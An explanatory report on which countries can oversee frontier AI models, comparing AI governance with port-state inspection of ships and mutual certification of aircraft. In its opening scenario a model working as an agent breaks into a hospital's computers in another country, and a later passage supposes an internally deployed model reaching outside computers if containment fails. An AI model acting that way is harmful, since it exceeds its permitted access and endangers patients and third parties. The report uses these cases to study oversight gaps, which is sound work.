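# Which country oversees a frontier AI system: where it is built, hosted, certified and used

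## The countries an AI system touches and what each can do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Laws often identify these models by how much computing was used to train them. Most companies that build them are in the United States or China, but their customers are nearly everywhere, and the data centres that train and run AI models are in dozens of countries. Governments have started to write rules for frontier models, for instance on safety tests, accident reports and protection against theft. But national laws have limited reach, and a single model may be subject to several governments at once, or to none with much power over it.

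Suppose a company in country A trains a model in a rented data centre in country B. For some weeks only the company's own engineers use the model, and then the company sells access over the internet to customers in country C. Later the model, working as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software), breaks into the computers of a hospital in country D, where the company has never had a customer.

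The home country is where the developer is based and does its main development work. The host country is where the data centre that trains or runs the model stands. A market country is one where the developer offers the model to residents, and its position resembles that of a country whose port a foreign ship visits. An affected country is one where the model does harm, whether or not anyone there can buy it. One country often fills several of these roles. The United States, for example, is commonly the home, host and market country for the same model.

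### What each country can see and compel

Country A has the earliest and widest access. The company's engineers and the managers who decide on a release work there. The company controls the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), wherever they are stored, and keeps the logs and test results. If its law allows, Country A's government can question staff, demand documents, order tests and forbid a release, even before training begins.

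Home governments know much less about frontier AI systems than they could. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements cover most frontier development, so outsiders know mainly what companies have chosen to disclose. Developers don't sell copies of closed models, so a regulator can't buy one to test as it could a car. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, responds to this lack of information. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and has public bodies check their claims.

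Country B has less information about the system but can get it early. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), data-centre operators already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. An operator could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing the job has used. Without access to the customer's own code and data, it could not tell what the model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The operator can also cut a customer off, so Country B could act through it to detect and halt a training run before anybody in C or D had heard of the model. Country B has this power only while the work stays in the country, and the company can copy the weights to a data centre in another country.

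Some host countries are also better placed than others to oversee AI systems. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) of six large providers in October 2023. They found regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors needed for AI work. Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training, was available only in the United States and the Netherlands. Many other host countries had only older chips, which are more useful for running finished models than for training new ones, so these countries become involved after the main decisions about training have been made. The count left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips, and many data centres have been built in the three years since.

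The data centre's operator may be from yet another country. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% when measured by investment value. These figures are rough because they rest on public reports up to 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so a government that builds data centres at home for independence may still share authority over them with Washington or Beijing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to shield sensitive work from such laws by restricting non-European providers. Saudi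 Arabia, by contrast, has considered a draft law that would let a provider choose the law of a customer's home country to govern content on Saudi machines, although the kingdom would keep a right to act against harmful uses, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Country C becomes involved when the model is released. Its regulators can test the model as any customer can, and they can question local businesses that build on it. Hadfield notes that outside testers cannot see which filters shape the answers or whether the company later changes the model. C can, however, set conditions for sale. The European Parliament, for example, has asked the EU to bar models from its market if their training did not respect EU copyright rules, even if the training took place abroad. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) treats this as a substitute for jurisdiction over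 foreign training, and adds that the request is not binding and may conflict with world trade rules.

Country D has the hospital's own records of the break-in, which may not identify the model. It has no sales to suspend and no local office to visit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but someone in Country A has to write the report and agree to send it.

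### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction that a state may have. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* describes them as jurisdiction to prescribe (to make law for a person, property or conduct), to adjudicate (to apply that law, usually in court) and to enforce (to compel obedience, usually through the police).

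The first power is generous. A state may make rules for anything with which it has a "genuine connection", and in the example three kinds of connection do most of the work:

- Territory covers what happens inside a country's borders, such as the training run in B and the sales in C.
- Nationality covers what a country's own people and companies do abroad, so A may regulate its company's training run in B. The American law against bribing foreign officials works this way.
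- Effects cover conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect inside the country. Many states use this basis against foreign cartels that distort competition in their home markets, and it gives D a claim over the company in A.

A state may also legislate against foreign acts directed at its security, which could matter if the user were a defence ministry instead of a hospital. International law has no rule for ranking these claims to jurisdiction. All four countries may lawfully regulate the same model, and their rules may differ.

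Domestic law often sets the tighter limit. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only to conduct inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. A country can therefore have the right to regulate a foreign developer but no statute that does so.

A country can generally enforce its laws only within its borders. D's parliament can make the break-in a crime for foreign and local companies alike, and a court in D can impose a fine. But D's police cannot search an office in A or seize a server in B, and the company has no bank account in D from which to collect the fine. D therefore cannot enforce the judgment without help from A or B. Country C has somewhat more power, because it can forbid local businesses to use the model and because a company that wants to keep selling there has a reason to pay its fines. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules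 for models in use, likewise concludes that a domestic regulator has direct authority over the businesses and users inside its territory, but none over a foreign provider that does not sell there.

### Developer states and deployer states

*Global AI Governance—Part 1*, written by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer for Oxford's law faculty, classifies countries by whether their companies develop general-purpose AI models or adapt them for particular uses. Developer states are home to companies that build leading models. The paper counts perhaps two to four of these states, chiefly the United States and China. Nearly every other country is a deployer state, whose businesses use models built by others. Some countries fall in between because their firms modify foreign models so heavily that the law may treat those firms as developers.

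*Global AI Governance—Part 2* argues that deployer states should focus on regulating local deployers. A firm that sells medical software built on a foreign model has staff and assets that local courts can reach. It also has many competitors and lacks a global platform's market power, and the competitors that follow the law will want the regulator to act against those that don't. The argument depends on the market for AI applications staying diverse, which the post predicts but does not demonstrate.

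It also leaves a gap, as they acknowledge, because deployers cannot remove every risk in a model that someone else built. In the hospital's case, there is no deployer in D. Only a few countries, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their rules on companies abroad. They suggest that the others form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. Their main example is the EU, which has a very large market and shared institutions, so it is weak evidence of what a loose group of small states could achieve.

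So far, few such states examine the models themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 97 provisions in sector-specific rules. Twenty-five applied to AI providers, and only four targeted the general-purpose model itself for evaluation, three in Singapore and one in Britain.

### Registration, certification and inspection

A government that wants to oversee something made elsewhere can check whether it has been registered, certified or inspected. Registration records that a thing exists and who is responsible for it. Certification is a statement by an authority, or by a body it has approved, that the thing meets a standard. Inspection is an examination of the thing itself, which may show that the certificate is out of date or was wrong from the start. For example, an inspection may find bad brakes on a car that is registered and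 has an approved design.

In AI, "registration" can mean incorporating a company, which establishes its legal seat and an address where it can be sued, or entering a particular model in a government file. Hadfield found that the United States requires only ordinary business registration, apart from rules for products such as medical devices that may contain AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots.

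Hadfield has proposed an American register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of, but they would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, so foreign developers who wanted American customers would have to register too, and suspending a model's entry would quickly shut it out of the market.

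Most frontier models today have no certificate comparable to an aircraft's. China comes closest. A 2024 draft standard, which Hadfield cites, made a model's licensing depend partly on whether it answered a set share of test questions correctly. In the United States, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

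Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, replies in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. He has a point about the government's power, but a certificate also shows third parties which standard a product has met. In October, the administration had still not published its framework (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so a regulator in country C could not learn from an American go-ahead what the tests had covered.

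Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's tests, certificates or inspections. This spares companies repeated checks and lets small regulators rely on the work of large ones, but it requires checks that a foreign regulator can understand and trust. Where standards differ, companies can practise regulatory arbitrage, choosing where to register, develop or host in order to come under weaker rules. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) describes this incentive among sellers of crypto tokens, who could move cheaply and had reason to sell from Europe after the American securities regulator signalled a tougher line in July 2017. OpenAI has warned that AI development will likewise go where oversight is lightest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes that warning as part of an industry case against regulation, which the paper rejects. Whether AI companies do move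 is an empirical question.

### How a model differs from a ship in port

The best-known remedy for weak oversight by another country comes from shipping. The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, has the primary duty to supervise it, but any country whose port it enters may inspect and detain it. This second check, called port state control, works because the ship is physically in the port.

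When customers in C use a model over the internet, its weights stay in B. If C blocks the service, the company loses its sales there but continues to operate everywhere else, whereas a detained ship earns nothing from anyone. The home country has the power to stop the service everywhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that an administrative order can cut off foreign customers' access to such a model at any time and without notice.

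Some developers publish their models' weights for download, and no government can recall the copies. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that these open models are freely accessible anywhere, even though their legality may differ from country to country. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. If a business in C runs a downloaded model on its own machines, C's law can reach the model through that business, which is a local deployer with a local address. Running its own copy also protects the business from a foreign order to switch the service off, at least until it needs a newer version.

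Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any release. A ship has to call at ports to earn money, but a model can write software and run experiments for its developer for months, and can reach outside computers if its containment fails, without any sale on which country C could impose conditions. During that time only the home country and the host country have any direct power over it, and several incidents in 2026 showed how little the law required of developers at this stage.

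Shipping, aviation and recent disputes over AI bear on three questions. How does the place where a company builds, hosts or sells a system change the rules it faces? Which country's oversight finds faults and gets them corrected? And what do regulators do when they think oversight elsewhere is weak?

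## Ships: registration in one country, inspection in another

A merchant ship can belong to a Greek company, fly the flag of Liberia and carry cargo between Brazil and the Netherlands. No country owns the high seas, so the law of the sea places each ship there under the authority of its flag state, the country whose flag it flies. Some flag states supervise their ships poorly, so port authorities in Europe agreed to inspect visiting ships themselves and share the results.

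### Flag states and open registries

The main rules are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the UN agency for shipping), describes two core duties. Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state that registers it, known as the flag state. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. Flag states must also follow generally accepted safety rules and hold an inquiry when one of their ships causes a serious accident on the high seas that harms another country's people or property.

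A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with few exceptions. Other states generally may not interfere with the ship there, even if they suspect it is unsafe.

Many states register only ships with some national connection, such as a local owner. An open registry, often called a flag of convenience, accepts foreign owners. According to *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025), Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted many shipowners after the Second World War with lower taxes and lighter regulation. Trade unions objected that these states could not enforce safety and labour rules on ships they rarely saw. Open registries now hold more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. An owner can therefore choose a regulator when registering a ship, and switch if that regulator becomes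 too demanding.

The genuine link requirement was an attempt to limit this choice. The UN's International Law Commission proposed it in 1956, and its draft would have made the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. Governments dropped that condition at a 1958 conference. They kept the requirement but never defined it or set a penalty for breaking it.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered the question in 1999, in a case about the *Saiga*, a ship registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it didn't have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or operator and so could not control the ship. The Tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively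 and gives other states no grounds to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report the matter to the flag state.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho accepts that foreign ownership is a poor test of control. A small state can supervise a large fleet through offices in major ports and private inspection companies, and it can remove bad ships from its register. But he thinks the Tribunal confused the validity of a registration with the question of whether other states must respect the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. In his view, they may refuse when a flag state is plainly unwilling to control its ships. He is proposing a way to read the law, and he concedes that unwillingness may be hard to prove.

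### How port inspections work

A country has much more power over a foreign ship in its own port than over one at sea. In 1978, eight North Sea states agreed to coordinate their inspections. In January 1982, the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which took effect that July. It now has 27 active members, including Canada, and Russia has been suspended since May 2022. The Memorandum is voluntary, but an EU directive based on it binds EU member states.

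The signatories wanted to avoid distorting competition between ports. If only one port inspected strictly, it could lose traffic to a more lenient neighbour, so each authority had reason to want the others to inspect too. At first, each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Since 2011 the members have chosen which ships to inspect based on risk.

Ships report before they arrive, and a shared database called THETIS gives each one a risk profile. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the points used to identify high-risk ships. A tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship gets two, and any ship more than 12 years old gets one. A flag with a poor record adds one or two points, a poorly performing shipping company adds two, and a poor certifying body adds one. Five points make a ship high-risk. A 15-year-old oil tanker starts with three points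 and would reach five if it flew the flag of Cameroon, which adds two because its record is among the worst.

According to the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, high-risk ships become due for inspection five to six months after their last one in the region, standard-risk ships after 10 to 12 months, and low-risk ships after 24 to 36 months. A good flag can therefore save an owner time and money. Unexpected events can trigger an extra inspection.

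Port officers who board a ship check its certificates and general condition, and inspect it more closely if they find reason for concern. Most certificates come from private companies called classification societies, which survey ships on behalf of flag states. Port officers are not allowed to work for these companies or have a commercial interest in the ship or the port.

An officer who finds a fault records a deficiency and gives the ship's master a report. Under the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982), a consolidated text of the agreement, the authority tries to have every deficiency corrected, but may let a ship sail to another port for minor repairs. If a fault is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the ship normally has to stay until the hazard is gone. If the port cannot do the repair, the ship may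 go to the nearest suitable yard.

When the authority detains a ship, it must immediately notify the flag state and send it the inspection report. The owner pays for the inspection before the ship leaves. Owners can appeal, but the ship stays detained during the appeal.

Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region. In the consolidated text, which the members have since amended, the ban applies to a ship from a poorly performing flag after more than two detentions in 24 or 36 months, depending on the flag's rank. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve.

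Port state officers check ships against the international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions that the port state has joined. Under the rule of "no more favourable treatment", they apply the same standards to ships registered in countries that have not joined. Without this rule, owners would have a reason to register in countries that had joined the fewest conventions.

### Ranking flags by their detentions

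The Paris MoU ranks flags every year by how often its members detained their ships over the previous three years. It places them on a white, grey or black list, and these lists feed into the risk profiles. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the formula for the two limits:

black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the detention rate that the authorities treat as acceptable, currently 7%. The value of z, 1.645, sets a 95% margin for chance. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list.

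Suppose a flag's ships have had 100 inspections. At 7%, the expected number of detentions is seven. The square root of 100 × 0.07 × 0.93 is about 2.55, and 1.645 times that is about 4.20. The black limit is therefore 7 + 0.5 + 4.20, or 11.7, and the white limit is 7 − 0.5 − 4.20, or 2.3. A flag with two detentions or fewer is white, and one with twelve or more is black.

The margin matters most for small fleets. A flag with five detentions in 100 inspections is grey, but Panama is white with a higher rate of 5.9% (338 detentions in 5,731 inspections), because the larger sample makes its result much less likely to be due to luck. With fewer than 50 inspections, the white limit falls below zero, so even a flag with no detentions would not meet it. Poland and Canada are nevertheless on the published white list, with no detentions in 43 and 35 inspections respectively. Flags with fewer than 30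 inspections do not appear on any list.

The latest lists, for 2023 to 2025, have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. Cameroon is last, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections. Several open registries do well. The Marshall Islands, with a detention rate of 3.2%, and Liberia, with 4.4%, are both white, while South Korea and Latvia are grey. These figures cover only ships that visit the region, but they support the view that an open registry can supervise its ships adequately.

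In 2025 the members carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections) and issued 19 bans. The overall detention rate is well below the 7% yardstick, so a flag can be worse than average and still be white, as Panama is. The members plan to change the method in July 2027. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* explains the change for classification societies, which will rank high if their detention rate is below the overall average and low if it is at least twice the average. The method for flags will be consistent with this one, so Panama could lose its top ranking.

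### Evidence that inspections improve ships

Researchers have found it hard to show how many accidents port inspections prevent, because accident data are poor and nobody can observe an accident that an earlier repair prevented. In *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010) note a general consensus that inspections have made shipping safer, but say that few studies have measured the effect.

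The same three researchers had run a narrower test in a 2008 study, asking whether a ship has fewer deficiencies at its next inspection. They used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001, with statistical models that predict the number of deficiencies from a ship's age, type, flag and other traits. They then examined 874 repeat inspections and found that reported deficiencies were 63% lower at the next inspection.

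That is a large fall, but inspection may not have caused all of it. Authorities often choose ships they expect to be in poor condition, and a ship inspected at an unusually bad time will tend to look better later, even if nobody intervenes. The comparison also leaves out ships that never returned. An owner who expected another detention might have sent the ship elsewhere, sold it or scrapped it. A stronger test would take similar ships, inspect some of them at random, and compare them with the rest.

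Their 2010 study, which covers 42,071 inspections by members of a similar agreement in the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009, is less encouraging about particular faults. The researchers estimated how much a fault at one inspection raised the chance of the same kind of fault at the next, allowing for the ship's age and type. The chance rose by about 17 percentage points for fire safety and about 16 for stability and structure. They found no clear effect for management faults. Both studies can be right, since a bad ship may improve after an inspection and still be worse than most others. The researchers suggest that some repairs, especially on old ships, cost more than owners are willing to pay.

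Inspectors also differ. Fire safety made up a larger share of the faults recorded in Australia than in most other countries in the study, even after adjusting for the kinds of ships that called there. Mejia and colleagues think that authorities may have different priorities. A deficiency count therefore depends partly on what the inspector was looking for. However, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, found that differences between countries' detention rates mainly reflected the ships that visited them. The ship's age contributed 40% to detention, its classification society 31% and the place of inspection 17%.

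Recent trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2023)271* (2023) reported that the safety of ships calling at EU ports had improved considerably over a decade. But the Paris MoU's detention rate rose from 4.03% in 2024 to 4.18% in 2025, and its officials worry that standards may be slipping. A higher rate could mean ships are getting worse or inspectors are getting better at choosing which to board.

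Inspections find problems that certificates do not show. In late 2025, Paris MoU members checked how ships manage ballast water, which can carry invasive species between ports. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that most ships had the right documents, but some had equipment that did not work properly or crews who did not know the procedures.

### Ships that avoid inspection

Port inspections work only on ships that come into port. Since Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in late 2022, many old tankers have joined a "shadow fleet" that carries oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz of about 600 such tankers, roughly 17% of the world's tanker fleet. They often transfer oil between ships at sea and avoid ports where inspectors might board them. They may still pass near European coasts, where an accident could cause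 a major spill.

Some of these tankers use false flags, meaning the country named on their papers never registered them. They are legally stateless, and any state may enforce its laws against them. Others have valid registrations from countries that seem willing to shelter them. Gabon handed its registry to a company in the United Arab Emirates in 2018, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made it the world's fastest-growing registry by tonnage. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025.

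Some of the large open registries have refused these ships or struck them off, often at the request of governments that impose sanctions. Many owners then moved to less established registries, so stricter oversight by the leading flag states pushed some of the most dangerous ships towards countries that supervised them less. The Paris MoU is writing guidance for its officers on suspected false flags, but it acknowledges that port inspections cannot deal with ships that deliberately stay away.

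### Audits of flag states

The IMO also audits flag states. These audits, voluntary at first and compulsory since 2016, check whether a country has the laws, staff and procedures to carry out its duties under the main shipping conventions. Auditors can find an underlying problem that ship inspections might miss, such as a registry with too few surveyors. International aviation has a comparable system for auditing national regulators.

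The Paris MoU uses these audits in its risk profiles. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag state is on the white list and has provided evidence of an IMO audit. The published criterion requires only that the audit took place, so a country could meet it with a poor result. The detention record is a separate check on how the country's ships perform. Switzerland and Slovenia have been audited, but their ships cannot qualify as low-risk because too few of them visited the region for either country to reach the white list.

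### What AI would need to copy this system

Regulators would need to define when a foreign model enters their country. The closest equivalent to a ship arriving in port is a release to local customers, or a major update to a model already on sale. The country could require notice before either one, as ports do, and forbid sales until it finished its tests. These checks would miss internal deployment, much as port inspections miss tankers that stay at sea.

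A port officer can open a fire door to see whether it works. To check a developer's safety claims as directly, a regulator would need a fixed version of the model, its test results and records of incidents, which is more than a customer's access provides. Inspectors would also need common standards. Officers in Spain and Norway can rely on each other's findings because they check ships against the same conventions, but governments have not agreed on anything as detailed for frontier models.

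Shared records would let one country act on another's findings. Every large merchant ship has an identification number that stays the same when its name or flag changes, so an owner cannot easily erase a bad record. AI developers update their models often and may sell one model under several names, so a shared database would need a reliable way to identify each version. Developers would also have to trust regulators with confidential results.

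Even with good records, regulators could not rank home countries for AI as the Paris MoU ranks flags. The MoU's formula needs at least 30 inspections per flag over three years and works best with hundreds. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, and each company releases only a few. To judge whether another country's oversight was reliable, regulators would have to examine that country's regulator directly, as the IMO's auditors do.

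## Aircraft: relying on another country's certificate

Port officers inspect foreign ships because a flag state's certificates may be wrong. Aviation authorities also check some foreign aircraft on the ground, but they rely much more on one another's certificates. An airliner registered in Kenya can land in Paris even though no French official has ever examined its design. Authorities therefore work hard to find out which foreign regulators are reliable.

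### Article 33 of the Chicago Convention

The main rules are in *The Chicago Convention* (1944), the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN agency for aviation. Under article 31, every aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country where it is registered. Article 33 obliges other member countries to recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO sets.

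A country whose rules are stricter than the international minimum can't turn away a foreign aircraft merely because it would fail them. The Convention allows a country to depart from an ICAO standard, but the country must notify ICAO, which tells the other members. However, if an aircraft failed an airworthiness standard when its home authority certified it, the certificate must list the failures, and the aircraft needs permission from each country it enters.

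The condition in article 33 concerns a country's requirements. A government could copy ICAO's standards into its law but employ too few inspectors to apply them, and a foreign authority would not notice this from reading the law.

### Certifying a design and validating it abroad

A certificate of airworthiness covers one aircraft. Regulators approve the design separately, in a type certificate, so that they don't have to repeat the work for every aircraft built. The manufacturer applies to the authority in the country of design, and the two settle which requirements the design must meet. The manufacturer then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets them. Once the authority is satisfied, it issues the type certificate.

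Other countries then decide whether to allow the aircraft type onto their own registers. They typically validate the first regulator's decision but may refuse or ask for more data, according to Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft*.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out how closely they check each other's approvals in their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2019). Each agency accepts some of the other's approvals without issuing its own, gives straightforward projects a streamlined validation and examines the rest more closely. Each must treat the other's findings as its own. The agencies record the hours they spend on complex validations because they want to reduce that time, and they audit samples of each other's approvals. An audit cannot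 reopen an earlier certificate unless it reveals an unsafe condition.

The two authorities also recognise each other's systems for delegating work to industry. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to make findings on its behalf, so when the European authority relies on the FAA, it may be relying on findings made by Boeing's engineers.

### Three ways of checking the regulator

ICAO has audited its member countries' oversight since 1999. Its auditors ask a standard set of questions about eight "critical elements", which include aviation law, inspectors' training, the surveillance of airlines and the handling of known safety problems. The main result is the percentage of requirements the country has put into practice. When a country lets an airline operate despite an immediate safety risk, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground airlines, so the consequences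 depend on what other governments do with the results.

The FAA uses the same eight elements to rate countries whose airlines fly to the United States or share flight codes with U.S. airlines. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the rating covers a country's ability to oversee airlines, not the individual airlines. The FAA normally visits the foreign authority and works through a checklist, but its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) allows it to use other reliable information instead of a visit.

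A country is rated Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot put their own flight codes on those flights. Because there are only two ratings, a country that narrowly fails gets the same rating as one with hardly any inspectors.

The EU Air Safety List has harsher consequences. The European Commission decides, on the advice of experts from member states, which airlines may not fly to, from or over the EU. It can list a single airline after finding faults in its operations, or every airline a country certifies if it considers the national authority inadequate. In June 2026 the list had 154 banned airlines, according to *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* in The Brussels Times. Of these, 126 came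 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 from Russia and six from elsewhere.

In December 2024 the Commission banned only Air Tanzania, after EASA had refused it an authorisation, according to AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024). In June 2025 it extended the ban to every airline certified in Tanzania. KT Press's *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in November 2026 and applied regardless of an airline's size or reputation. A good airline can therefore be banned because of its regulator's failings, though the Commission sometimes makes exceptions, as it has for two Angolan airlines. A banned airline may also be able to hire aircraft and crew from an approved one.

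A country can take a long time to get off the list. The Commission banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026, citing progress in the country's oversight. Shortly before, the Kyrgyz authority had suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation, 2026). *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (European Commission, 2026) also cites a survey in which seven in ten Europeans considered the list effective. The survey is evidence of passengers' confidence, but it doesn't show whether bans improve foreign regulators.

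Liberia is one of the 16 countries, although its ships' record in European ports is good enough to put it on the white list. A country's competence in one industry is evidently a poor guide to its competence in another, so governments should be careful about assuming that a respected aviation or medicines regulator will also oversee AI well.

### Mexico loses and regains its rating

In May 2021, the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 after finding that the country's aviation authority fell short of ICAO standards in several areas, according to Simple Flying's *What Is An FAA Category One Safety Rating?* (2021). Mexican airlines kept their flights to the United States but could not add routes, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Delta had to remove its code from flights operated by its partner Aeromexico. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, so the downgrade gave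 them an advantage over Mexican competitors that may have been safe.

Mexico changed its aviation law, and its aviation authority worked with FAA experts on the faults. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating in September 2023, after about 28 months. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Mexico in Category 1 in April 2025. The threat of lost business gave both the government and the airlines a reason to fix the regulator.

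These assessments are slow. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA reassessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and discussed the results with the country's aviation authority in February 2019, before downgrading it from the Category 1 rating it had held since 1996. A foreign regulator may therefore rely on a rating without knowing that it is out of date.

### What the FAA left to Boeing

Such checks tend to find weak authorities in countries with limited resources, but the Boeing 737 MAX exposed a failure at the FAA, which other authorities had long treated as a leader.

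The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017 as a new version of the 737, which dates from the 1960s. Its engines differed in size and position from those of earlier models. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

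The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had a chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. It published its findings in October 2019 as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*.

The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals and findings to a unit of Boeing employees. Most aviation authorities delegate some work, and the reviewers had no objection in principle, but they thought the FAA knew too little about what Boeing was doing. Its oversight office had too few specialists, and some had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently the work that Boeing proposed to certify the system. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on Boeing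 engineers acting for the FAA.

Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds during development, which made a relatively mild system much more aggressive. JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments to match. Boeing also dropped the description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' manual, and the FAA board that evaluated pilot training was not fully aware of what the software did.

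Some of the fault lay in the rules. When an aircraft is modified, the FAA requires a new assessment of the parts that change and the parts they affect, while other parts can keep meeting older requirements. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it handled the combined effect of many changes badly. They warned that an aircraft could comply with every applicable requirement and still be unsafe. Article 33 does not protect against this kind of error, because a certificate for a dangerous design can still meet the article's condition.

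### Grounding the MAX and letting it fly again

China and then Indonesia grounded their MAX fleets on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The FAA told airlines that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain and then EASA stopped MAX flights. Canada followed on 13 March, a few hours before the FAA prohibited flights in the United States. The foreign authorities had all accepted the American approval, but each could still close its own airspace without waiting for the FAA to admit a mistake.

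They also wanted to check Boeing's corrections themselves. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020. EASA sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft, and it looked beyond MCAS at the rest of the flight controls and at how crews would respond to failures. It approved the MAX in January 2021 with some conditions that the FAA had not imposed. For example, it allowed pilots to disconnect a false stall warning that might distract them, and it barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. EASA also got Boeing to agree to make the aircraft more resistant to faulty readings from the sensors that had wrongly triggered MCAS.

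China's regulator required approved design changes, proper pilot retraining and clear conclusions from the accident investigations. It ran its own test flight in August 2021 and approved the modified aircraft that December, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The delay is hard to attribute to technical concerns alone, because the pandemic had cut demand and China was in a trade dispute with the United States.

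The United States now requires the sensor improvements too. In October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version, with an enhanced system for measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that existing MAX aircraft must have similar protections by October 2029. Passengers on American airlines will benefit from work that a foreign regulator insisted on.

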